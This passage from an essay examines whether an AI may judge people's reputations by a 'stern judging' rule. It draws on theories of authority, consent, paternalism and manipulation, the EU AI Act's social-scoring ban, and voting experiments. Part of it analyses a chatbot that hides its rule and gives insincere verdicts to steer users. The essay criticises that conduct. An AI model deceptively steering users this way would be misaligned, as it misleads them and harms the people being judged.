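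On this account, a directive replaces some of a person's own reasons instead of being weighed against them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives the example of a manager. Employees should do the task the manager assigns even if they think another would be more efficient, but they may still object that the task is dangerous or immoral.

The same entry distinguishes practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to act, from theoretical authorities, whose judgements are reasons to believe. A chatbot that calls Bob's favour wrong could at most be a theoretical authority for the colleague who asked. A platform that lowers members' ratings for helping people with bad ratings is in effect telling them not to help, so it needs practical authority.

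If payoffs were the only reasons members of such a platform had, whether they would do better by following it would depend on how many others did. In the earlier calculation for two gossip groups, followers of stern judging earned less than lenient people while they were few, and more once they were common. An AI could therefore pass Raz's test for its later followers but fail it for the early ones, whose obedience would have made the later success possible.

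People also have reasons that a payoff leaves out. If Alice's mother is ill, that gives Bob a reason to cover the shift, but stern judging doesn't count it. The platform might still help him deal with habitual free riders he doesn't know, so under Raz's test it could have authority over some decisions and not others.

Raz's theory also requires that followers be able to know that an authority is legitimate, or at least form reliable beliefs about it. Placani criticizes the theory over this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. A chatbot would have difficulty meeting it, because a user in a private conversation cannot see how many other people accept its verdicts or whether they agree about Alice. A platform could publish this information.

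*Authority and Expertise* adds that an expert's authority makes up for other people's unreliability, so it fails if they face much the same problem in deciding whether to obey. Someone who cannot tell which assessment rule is best may be no better at choosing which AI to follow. The choice of AI matters a great deal, because the models that Pires and colleagues tested disagreed widely about people like Bob.

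A chatbot that used stern judging would therefore have little claim to authority under either theory. A well-run platform might pass Raz's test, but *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the test does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. If that is right, a platform could serve its members well and still owe them a say in how it judges them.

### Consent, notice and justification

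The majority's assessment rule appears to avoid these problems because most people already judge by it. Its supporters can appeal to consent, fair notice, and the need to justify a rule to the people who live under it.

Consent gives the weakest support. Nobody asked Bob to agree to the majority's rule or to stern judging. He may have consented tacitly by living among people who judge by the majority's rule, but the conditions for tacit consent are strict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher A. John Simmons requires that everyone understand the behaviour as consent, and that people know how and when to consent, can do so easily, and can refuse without too much harm to themselves. Bob could avoid his colleagues' opinions only by leaving his job.

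An AI developer would have even more trouble claiming tacit consent. In an example by Lea Brilmayer, described in the encyclopedia, a window washer swings into a board meeting and makes a proposal. The board members' silence does not count as agreement, because he had no standing to propose anything to them. A company would be in the same position if it took a lack of objections to mean that everyone in Bob's town had accepted its chatbot's rule. Bob might not even know that his colleague had asked the chatbot about him.

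Fair notice is a stronger argument. People should be able to find out beforehand which acts will count against them. Estlund argues similarly that people cannot consent to an authority without knowing it, because the purpose of consent is to let them decide whether to be under one. When Bob agreed to cover Alice's shift, he had no way of knowing this would count against him. Participants in the Japanese restaurant experiment rated donors who acted as Bob did highly, so he could reasonably have expected approval.

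The platform could publish its rule, but Bob would also need to know Alice's current rating. If he tries to follow stern judging but is wrong about the recipient's rating one time in ten, he will get a bad reputation one time in ten, even if he and the AI make no other mistakes. Under the typical human judgement, he can help anyone without risking his reputation, so he needs much less information to keep it good.

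The third argument concerns disagreement about values. According to *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023), the philosopher Iason Gabriel separates the technical problem of encoding values in an AI from the normative problem of choosing them, in work that includes *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). The normative problem arises because people disagree about Bob, but the technical problem would remain even if they agreed. Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argued in 2025 that principles for AI should come from fair processes and be open to public justification, according to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026).

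The platform could defend stern judging to Bob by telling him that if people like him keep a good reputation, too few members will be willing to refuse free riders. He could reply that Alice is not a free rider, or that members disagree too much about one another for the rule to work. He could also say that he should not lose his reputation for a kind act, whatever the long-term benefits. The majority rule is easier to justify to him because, if his reputation is good, he keeps it whether he helps Alice or refuses. Alice has more to complain about, since anyone can refuse her without harming their own reputation.

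So a rule can be popular without being acceptable to everyone. The same 2026 paper describes contractualist proposals to align AI with norms that diverse stakeholders would endorse, instead of adding up their preferences. Under these proposals, the majority's rule would qualify only if the minority could endorse it too.

A developer might try to test a justification by having a language model produce the objections Bob and Alice would make. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* calls this a "soft" version of an idea from Jürgen Habermas, who wanted people to argue with those affected rather than merely imagine their replies. It also cites Flechtner's 2026 finding that simulations with current language models fall short of standards for deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions. Simulated objections are a poor substitute for asking Bob, though they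 may help a developer improve a rule.

### Objections to the majority's authority

Estlund's question about who made the experts boss also applies to the majority. In an online debate with him, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that a ruling majority bosses people around as much as a panel of experts would. Estlund accepted in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that both boss people, and added that some bosses can be legitimate. He objected to "because I know best" as the reason for being boss. Caplan answered in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that this reason, if true, seems much better than "because there are more of us".

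A belief isn't right just because most people hold it. If 90 per cent of a town thought that nobody should help the unemployed, their agreement would be no evidence that they had considered the matter well. An AI following the majority rule would still present their opinion as a verdict on anyone who helped.

Prejudice is a more serious problem, and it can affect either the assessment rule or the reputations people apply it to. Suppose most of Bob's town thinks badly of a newcomer because of her accent, and the AI adopts that opinion. If Bob gives her a lift, he earns a good reputation under the typical human judgement and a bad one under stern judging. If he refuses because of her accent, his reputation stays the same under the human judgement and becomes good under stern judging. Stern judging would therefore enforce the majority's prejudice more than the majority's own rule would. But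 even the majority's rule would let people shun the newcomer without harming their reputations, so a developer who followed it would still need to exclude opinions based on accent or origin.

The person judged is often not the one who asked for the judgement. A colleague who asks a chatbot about Bob can choose the chatbot, change its settings or ignore its answer. Bob has no such control, although the answer may affect whether people help him. An AI that applies each user's own rule respects the user's views but subjects Bob to whatever rule that user holds. The majority rule gives him some protection against an unusually harsh user, but only if he accepts the majority's standards.

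Holding a rule is also different from authorizing someone else to enforce it. Participants in the Japanese experiments revealed how they judge donors, but nobody asked them whether a machine should judge donors the same way.

### Attitudes to moral scoring by machines

In *Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals*, Purcell and Bonnefon (2023) asked a representative sample of 446 people in the United Kingdom whether AI should score various traits. The table gives their answers as percentages. The remaining participants chose the middle of the scale.

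| Type of trait | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 40 | 26 |
| Mental health | 49 | 24 |
| Other psychological traits | 35 | 29 |

More people opposed moral scoring than supported it, but opponents were not a majority. People found scoring more acceptable when they expected the AI to do it well. They were less willing to let AI score negative traits than positive ones.

Better technology may not remove the resistance. In two further studies with nearly 1,000 people, Purcell and Bonnefon sorted each participant into one of 16 moral profiles, based on how much they valued care, fairness, loyalty and authority. Participants then guessed how common their own profile was. In the first study, 88 per cent thought it was rarer than it was. In the second, participants were paid for correct guesses, but the bias remained. In a final study with 506 people, participants expected AI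 to be less accurate about unusual profiles. Those who expected this most strongly also tended to expect AI to score their own profile less accurately.

These results bear only indirectly on Bob. Purcell and Bonnefon asked about scoring a person's traits or values, whereas a chatbot may judge a single act. They did not ask whether people would prefer a human scorer, and they left out systems that only add up people's ratings of one another. Accuracy also means something different here, since an AI could apply stern judging to Bob without a mistake and he could still reject the rule. A developer can't assume that people who hold the majority rule also want an AI to score them by it, or that they would accept a stricter rule once the AI applied it reliably.

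### How a community could adopt another rule

Estlund models legitimate decisions on jury trials. If a properly run trial ends in an acquittal, nobody may punish the defendant privately, and if it ends in a conviction, the jailer may not let the prisoner go. These duties hold even when the verdict is wrong, provided that trials are better than chance at finding the truth. A coin toss would treat both sides equally, yet few people would feel bound by it. Estlund defends democracy in the same way. Within limits, even an unjust tax can bind people who had a chance to argue against it, because the procedure tends to produce good decisions and is acceptable to reasonable people.

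A community could therefore make stern judging legitimate by choosing it, even if most members don't judge that way by instinct. Members would first have to learn what the rule does, including that Bob loses his good name for helping Alice and that cooperation may fall while only some people follow it.

Legitimacy also depends on who votes. Suppose a restaurant has seven cooks and three waiters, and only the waiters swap shifts. If everyone votes on the rule for judging swaps, the cooks can impose one that will never apply to them. A better procedure would give the vote to the waiters, or require a majority of both groups. People who currently have a bad reputation are also a minority, and they could lose every vote. This is less likely if reputations change quickly, because other voters may soon have bad reputations themselves.

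After the vote, the platform would have to publish the rule, show members the ratings they need to follow it, and let them appeal their own ratings. If everyone is a discriminator under stern judging, bad reputations come only from accidents and misjudgements, so a perfect appeals process would clear them all. Discriminators would then have nobody to refuse help to, so unconditional helpers could spread among them, and free riders could take advantage of those helpers. This possible drawback is hardly a good reason to leave a mistaken rating in place.

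The community should also be able to vote again, so that everyone can stop following a shared verdict together. The simulations of public institutions suggest that people who stop alone may do worse than those who continue.

### A vote on a mechanism designed by an AI

People have voted on rules that an AI designed, although those rules distributed money rather than reputations. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used an investment game for four players. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. Each player chose how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent. A mechanism then divided the fund.

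The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. They then trained an AI to design a mechanism that would win the most votes from these simulated players. New groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's mechanism and ten under a rival mechanism, in varying order, then voted on which to use in the final rounds. A mechanism's chance of being used equalled its share of the group's four votes, so players had nothing to gain by voting against their preference.

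| Rival mechanism | Votes for the AI's mechanism | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 513 of 776 | 66% |
| Each player gets back their own contribution plus 60 per cent | 450 of 740 | 61% |
| Shares depend on the fraction of their coins that players contribute | 951 of 1,744 | 55% |
| A mechanism trained on simulated players who maximize their own earnings | 421 of 736 | 57% |

The third rival was the strongest. When the starting amounts were most unequal, the AI's mechanism won only 47 per cent of the votes against it, which was not reliably different from an even split. In another experiment, the researchers trained 61 people for about an hour to divide the fund and paid them £2 for each vote they won. Of the 244 players who compared these human referees with the AI's mechanism, 62 per cent preferred the AI's.

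The winning mechanism rewarded people for contributing a large fraction of what they had, so poorer players could do well. It gave almost nothing back to those who contributed less than about half of what they had. Koster and colleagues conclude that people in such dilemmas prefer mechanisms that allow sanctions against free riders. This suggests that a community might vote for a stricter rule than its members apply by instinct. But the sanctions fell on people who contributed little, and no player lost money for being kind to a free rider. The votes are therefore not evidence that people would accept stern judging's verdict that helping a free rider is bad, which simple standing rejects.

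The voters were the people whose money was at stake, and they had tried both options. A platform could copy this by running a lenient rule and a stern rule for a few weeks each before a vote, and it should also explain both rules. Players in the experiment learned the mechanisms only by using them, and the researchers acknowledge that an explanation might have changed the results. Players also didn't know whether a human or an AI was dividing the fund.

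A majority can still choose a rule that harms a minority. In the vote against the strongest rival, the losing side got 793 votes. Koster and colleagues warn of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest building in protections for minorities, as legal systems do. They also deny that their results support "AI government", and see the method as a way to design policies that elected people could adopt or reject.

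Their AI searched for the mechanism that people would vote for, not the one with the highest payoff. A developer could search for an assessment rule the same way. The result might be neither the rule most people hold nor stern judging, since people may vote for a rule they would not have thought of themselves.

### The European ban on social scoring

European law already limits what an AI's verdicts may lead to. Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain kinds of social scoring, and the ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* set out three conditions, all of which must hold:

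- Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system evaluates or classifies people or groups over a certain period of time, based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics.
- The resulting score leads, or could lead, to worse treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

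The ban covers companies as well as public authorities. A score can be a number, a ranking or a label, so "good" and "bad" would count. The AI's score need not be the only cause of the bad treatment, as long as it plays a sufficiently important part. The ban can apply even if one organization produces the score and another uses it. Rewards can also fall under the ban, because they leave other people worse off by comparison.

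One example in the Commission's guidelines comes close to scoring people on cooperation. In it, a municipality rates how trustworthy its residents are, partly by whether they volunteer enough and return library books on time, and withdraws benefits from those with low scores. The Commission treats this as prohibited because the penalties are out of proportion to the behaviour.

The Commission accepts that scoring can encourage good behaviour. It excludes from the ban lawful evaluation for a specific purpose, such as credit scoring, fraud detection and specific employee evaluations, if the data are relevant and any bad treatment is justified and proportionate. Ratings that users give a driver or host are also outside the ban, unless an AI combines them with other information and all the ban's conditions are met. The next table applies the guidelines to Bob. Its answers are interpretations,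 and no court has ruled on these cases.

| Use of the AI | Likely position under Article 5(1)(c) |
|---|---|
| A colleague asks a chatbot once whether Bob was right to help Alice | Probably outside the ban, because the AI judges one act and does not evaluate Bob over time |
| A restaurant's AI scores staff on months of shift swaps, and low scorers get worse shifts | The context is related, so the answer depends on whether the treatment is justified and proportionate |
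| A landlord uses the restaurant's score to reject Bob as a tenant | Probably prohibited, because housing is unrelated to shift swaps |

The restaurant would have to defend its treatment of Bob case by case, and the guidelines list fairness and social justice as considerations. If it used stern judging, it would find it hard to justify giving him worse shifts for doing a colleague a favour, but the ban does not rule out stern judging as such. The ban also does not protect a score just because most people agree with the rule behind it. The landlord's use would be just as doubtful if the restaurant had scored Bob by the majority rule.

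A Commission official told reporters that the guidelines are not legally binding, according to BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points to another law that may apply, the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. Bob might be able to invoke that right if his employer used the score to assign shifts. But the AI Act's Article 5(1)(c) does not require a vote on the assessment rule, so an employer could comply with it and still choose the rule without asking the staff.

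## Paternalism: correcting people's judgements for their own good

A chatbot can try to change what people think of Bob, though it cannot lower his rating or give him worse shifts. Suppose the colleague who asks about Bob believes he was kind to cover Alice's shift, and the chatbot tells her he was wrong. She may feel that the developer has no right to correct her opinions for her own good. Whether this charge of paternalism is fair depends on why the chatbot gives its verdict and how much it tells her.

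### Definitions of paternalism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin proposes that an act is paternalistic towards someone if it interferes with her liberty or autonomy, she has not consented to it, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will make her better off or promote her interests or values. Lying to her counts as interference, and so does withholding information she has a right to. An act can be paternalistic even if she doesn't object, since she may not know about it.

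Fox (2019), in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, quotes a definition by Jonathan Quong that depends more on what the paternalist thinks of the other person. In Quong's account, a paternalist tries to improve someone's welfare, interests or values in a particular decision because he doubts her ability to decide well, even with the relevant information. This is wrong partly because it treats her as having a lower status than his. If the developer merely thinks the colleague would change her mind once she understood how free riders spread, the chatbot can explain this to her without anyone doubting her ability to decide.

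Seana Shiffrin's account is broader. It covers anyone who substitutes their own judgement for another person's, on a matter that is legitimately the other person's, because they think they judge better. They need not be acting for that person's good. Fox objects that this would count someone as a paternalist for interrupting a fumbling questioner at a conference and asking the question properly. He argues that paternalists must act out of care for the person they interfere with, which excludes an impartial utilitarian who interferes only to maximize total happiness. A developer who corrected users' opinions only to raise the cooperation index would be much like that utilitarian.

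The table applies the four accounts to a case in which a chatbot condemns Bob without explaining its rule and the developer doubts that the colleague can judge Bob well. In the first column, the developer worries that the colleague will let Alice exploit her too.

| Account | Aim: protect the colleague from exploitation | Aim: more cooperation in the town |
|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | Paternalistic | Not paternalistic |
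| Quong | Paternalistic | Paternalistic only if she shares the aim |
| Shiffrin | Paternalistic | Paternalistic |
| Fox | Paternalistic if the developer cares about her | Not paternalistic |

A developer who corrects people's judgements only to increase cooperation is not a paternalist but can still be at fault. In Fox's view, care for the other person makes paternalism less insulting and partly excuses a paternalist who turns out to be wrong. This developer would not have that excuse.

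### Three ways to deliver the verdict

If the chatbot says only that Bob acted badly, the colleague will probably assume it judged him by ordinary standards. She can't consent to a rule she doesn't know about, and she doesn't know enough to discount the verdict. Dworkin's first two conditions therefore plausibly hold, and the charge of paternalism depends on the developer's aim.

Suppose the chatbot adds that it counts helping someone with a bad record as wrong, and that most people don't. The colleague can now disagree with the rule as well as the verdict. Dworkin does not regard a warning label on a cigarette packet as interference, and an openly stated verdict is much like that label. It may still annoy her, but so would a friend who said frankly that Bob was wrong.

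The chatbot could also say that Bob did well by the standard she seems to hold, then give the argument for stern judging. This fits what Joel Feinberg called soft paternalism, which allows people to inform someone or point out a flaw in her reasoning if they then respect her voluntary choice. Even a strict opponent of paternalism could accept this approach. But the chatbot should present the favourable verdict on Bob as hers, because claiming to share it would also mislead her.

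### Who gains from a stricter rule

The developer could not honestly claim to be acting for most users' own good. If stern judging raised cooperation as much as it does in the model of Pires and colleagues, and 100 people shared the gain equally, 99 per cent of it would go to people other than the user. People who adopted stern judging early would even be worse off, as they were in the calculation for two gossip groups.

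Influencing people for the benefit of others is common and isn't usually called paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a charity that shows pictures of starving children to encourage donations. Stern judging is closer to a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from a change that no one can make alone.

Dworkin's 1972 essay *Paternalism* starts from John Stuart Mill's principle that people may restrict someone's liberty only to protect others. But Mill also thought that a law could restrict people to give effect to their own judgement. He imagined factory workers who would all be better off working nine hours a day instead of ten for nearly the same wages. A worker who cut his hours alone would lose his job or a tenth of his pay. If everyone else cut theirs, he could gain by continuing to work ten. The workers might therefore need a law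 with penalties to get what they all wanted, although Mill did not recommend such a law.

Stern judging differs from Mill's example once most people have adopted it. In the gossip-group calculation, a small lenient minority earned less than the stern majority, so people had no reason to break away. The difficulty was getting most people to adopt the rule in the first place. A developer could ask users whether they would accept it if enough others did, and switch to it only when enough had agreed. A threshold of 36 per cent would leave followers better off than everyone else but worse off than before, so the developer would need a much higher one.

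If users understood stern judging and agreed to it, the AI would be carrying out their decision, so it would hardly be paternalistic towards them. Some users would still refuse, and Bob might not be a user at all, so his case is a question of legitimacy. The developer would also need people's actual answers. Some philosophers justify interference by what people would agree to if they had suitable knowledge and motives, but a developer who already favours stern judging could too easily assume that people would agree to it.

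If users would reject the rule even with everyone else following it, their reasons matter. Dworkin distinguishes weak paternalists, who interfere only when people choose bad means to their own ends, from strong paternalists, who also interfere with the ends. A colleague who wants more cooperation may believe that praising every favour is the best way to get it. She may be wrong, but she may well be right when people form their opinions privately. Another colleague may think that kindness to a shirker is good in itself, whatever it does to the cooperation index. She has made no mistake about means, so only a strong paternalist would correct her.

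### Interfering with beliefs

*Epistemic Paternalism* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2013) argues that people are sometimes justified in interfering with someone's inquiry, without her consent, for her own epistemic good, such as truer beliefs or a better understanding. *Epistemic Paternalism, Personal Sovereignty, and One's Own Good* (Croce, 2020) explains that such an act is paternalistic even if she would not have minded, because nobody consulted her.

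Croce gives the example of Kate and Jerry, who are choosing job applicants. Kate knows that Jerry is biased against women, so she gives him CVs that don't reveal the applicants' sex. Jerry judges better as a result, and the women benefit too. If a chatbot suspected that a user judged women more harshly than men, it could similarly leave out names when retelling his story.

But the colleague knows Alice's record and approves of Bob anyway, so she hasn't obviously got anything wrong. Persuading her that Bob acted badly would improve her beliefs only if stern judging were the correct moral standard. A high cooperation index may be a reason to want people to believe that it is, but it isn't evidence that the belief is true. The usual defence of epistemic paternalism therefore doesn't cover this case.

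A paternalistic defence would be difficult anyway. Ahlstrom-Vij allows an interference that improves someone's beliefs only if no other reasons count against it. Emma Bullock replies that there is always such a reason, because the interference violates the person's authority over her own inquiry. Croce thinks some interferences can survive this objection, but only in a limited range of cases. With stern judging, a further reason against interfering is that people who adopt the rule early may lose help from others.

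Joshi (2025), in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, points out that changing one belief can distort a person's reasoning about other things. If the colleague accepts that Bob was wrong, she may infer that he had a selfish motive or that Alice is worse than she thought. She may even refuse to cover for someone who is ill. Joshi concludes that paternalism is justified only when the paternalist has an exceptionally strong grasp of the evidence. A developer who doesn't know whether users share their opinions of one another is far from having that grasp.

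### Hidden steering

A silent stern verdict could also be called manipulative. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and people's intuitions may not be a reliable guide. In experiments from 2015, people on both the left and the right tended to support a method of influence when it served their own side's aims and oppose it when it served the other side's. It is therefore more useful to look at exactly what the chatbot hides.

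The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes degrees of transparency. Students in a cafeteria can see that the healthy food is at eye level, but they may not know that somebody put it there to improve their diet. Smokers can see both the warning on a packet and its purpose. An employer could also reveal how the influence works by telling employees that most people stick with a default pension plan. The colleague is in roughly the students' position, because she can see the verdict but not the aim behind it. An openly stern chatbot would tell her that it condemns such favours to discourage free riding. It could add that people tend to trust confident answers.

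Under one proposed test, a hidden influence limits someone's autonomy if she would reject it on learning of it, and it would then stop working. A developer could run this test by giving some users a stern verdict on Bob, explaining the rule and its purpose afterwards, and asking what they now think of him. If most went back to their original opinion, the verdict's effect had depended on their not knowing about the rule and its purpose.

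Sincerity also matters. A developer who thinks Bob did wrong can honestly have the chatbot say so. But if the developer thinks Bob did nothing wrong, and has the chatbot say he did because cooperation would increase if users believed it, the verdict is close to a lie. Good effects might sometimes justify a lie, but these effects are uncertain and the users have asked for an honest opinion.

The colleague's freedom to ignore the chatbot only partly answers the objection. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that people who have the final say on whether to use an AI's output may still lack control over what it does. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) notes that AI systems often phrase their output with authority, which hides the subjective judgements behind it. A flat statement that Bob acted badly hides such judgements in the same way.

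### The effects of agreeing with users

A defender of stern judging can reply that agreeing with users also influences them. If the chatbot tells everyone who approves of Bob that they are right, it reinforces the lenient rule and perhaps helps free riders. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler make a similar point about cafeterias, where some food has to be at eye level, so any arrangement will affect what people eat.

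This shows that the developer is responsible for a lenient chatbot too, but not that the chatbot is paternalistic. Under Dworkin's conditions, paternalism requires interference and a particular motive, and a chatbot can openly apply the user's own rule without either. If effects were enough, every answer would be paternalistic, and the word would no longer distinguish some answers from others.

Agreeing can still be wrong for other reasons, since it may flatter the user or reinforce a prejudice against the person they describe. *SIGMA* (2026) includes a principle that an AI should give frank assessments even when they are unwelcome. Under the same principle, the AI should explain risks and then respect the user's choice on matters that are legitimately the user's to decide, because users have to live with the consequences.

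That reason applies only partly to Bob's case. The colleague's opinion is her own, but Bob bears many of its consequences, so she has less claim to an agreeable answer about him than about her own diet. Respecting her choices doesn't require the chatbot to keep quiet about evidence in Bob's favour, or to repeat an accusation it has reason to doubt.

### Milder designs

*Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) criticizes existing approaches to AI alignment for treating safety and autonomy as a binary choice and leaving the strategies in between largely unspecified. An AI could disclose its steering, let people choose the rule, give facts without a verdict, or abstain, all of which lie between silent steering and simple agreement. Nobody appears to have measured how any of these strategies affects cooperation, so the losses below come from the models and assume that everyone is a discriminator unless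 stated otherwise.

**Disclosing the rule** answers the objection to hidden steering and lets users judge the rule for themselves. It doesn't help Bob, who may still lose his good name. How much disclosure reduces cooperation depends on how many users stop following the verdicts once they know the rule. In the gossip-group calculation, if adoption fell from 90 to 50 per cent, the share of encounters in which people help would fall from 93 to 86 per cent. Adoption might fall less than that. In a 2014 study of end-of-life care, telling people that someone had chosen a default because defaults usually work did not weaken the default's effect. But those people were making choices about their own care, and users might resist more when they learn why a chatbot condemned a friend.

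**Letting users choose.** If a user picks stern judging after a clear explanation, applying it is not paternalistic towards her, though Bob has still not consented. If a quarter of users chose stern judging and the rest chose simple standing, help would fall to 83 per cent, from 94 per cent if everyone chose the same rule. Users might also choose whichever rule favoured their friends, which the developer could reduce by asking them to choose before they describe a case. The developer would also have to set a default. Many users would probably keep it, so a stern default would need the same disclosure as a stern verdict.

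**Reporting facts without a verdict.** The chatbot could describe what Bob did, what is known about Alice and how opinion is divided, and leave the judgement to the user. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) lists similar ways for an AI to preserve a user's control, such as asking what matters most to her or saying that the decision is hers. This largely answers the complaint that the developer has substituted its judgement for hers. The choice of facts can still steer her, because "Bob helped a colleague who needed the night off" and "Bob covered for a shirker again" may both be true. Patients are likewise more willing to have an operation when told that 90 per cent survive than when told that 10 per cent die.

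Better facts could increase cooperation. If people judge by the typical human pattern and refusals leave a reputation unchanged, discriminators help in about 86 per cent of encounters when opinions are private and 97 per cent when they are public. A platform that gave everyone the same accurate facts could therefore achieve much of that increase without telling anyone how to judge, but a chatbot that heard only the user's side could not. Both designs give up the extra protection that stern judging provides against unconditional helpers and the free riders who follow them.

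**Withholding judgement in contested cases.** The AI could judge donors only when the recipient has a good reputation, as under the staying rule. This would avoid imposing either side's view where people and theorists disagree most. If few people had bad reputations, the AI would rarely have to withhold judgement. Sasaki and colleagues add that assessing fewer encounters saves effort, which reduces the temptation to leave the judging to others.

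Staying silent can still affect people's reputations. People in the experiments of Yamamoto and colleagues rated refusing to help a bad recipient as neither good nor bad, so an AI that withholds judgement on such a refusal responds much as they did. But they approved of helping a bad recipient, as Bob did when he covered Alice's shift, and the AI's silence would deny him that credit. If he already had a bad name, covering the shift could not repair it. Users might also notice that the AI praises other favours but not this one, and take its silence as criticism of him or of Alice.

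The harm depends mainly on whether users keep judging for themselves. If everyone left reputations unchanged whenever the AI did, discriminators would still help in about 97 per cent of encounters under public assessment. But unconditional helpers would have reputations as good as those of discriminators, so they could spread by chance, as they do under simple standing.

Under private assessment, the result is much worse. Let *r* be the chance that one person thinks well of another. A donor's reputation changes only when the observer thinks well of the recipient. The donor then means to help with probability *r* and refuses with probability 1 − *r*. With both error rates at 0.01, reputations settle when

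*r* = 0.9802*r* + 0.01(1 − *r*),

which gives an *r* of about 0.34, the same as under image scoring. Discriminators would help in only about a third of encounters. They keep losing their good names by refusing people whom the observer likes, and they get no credit for helping people whom the observer dislikes.

If users instead made their own lenient judgements when the chatbot abstained, *r* would be about 0.87. A chatbot that abstains should therefore say it is leaving the question to the user, and not suggest there is nothing to judge.
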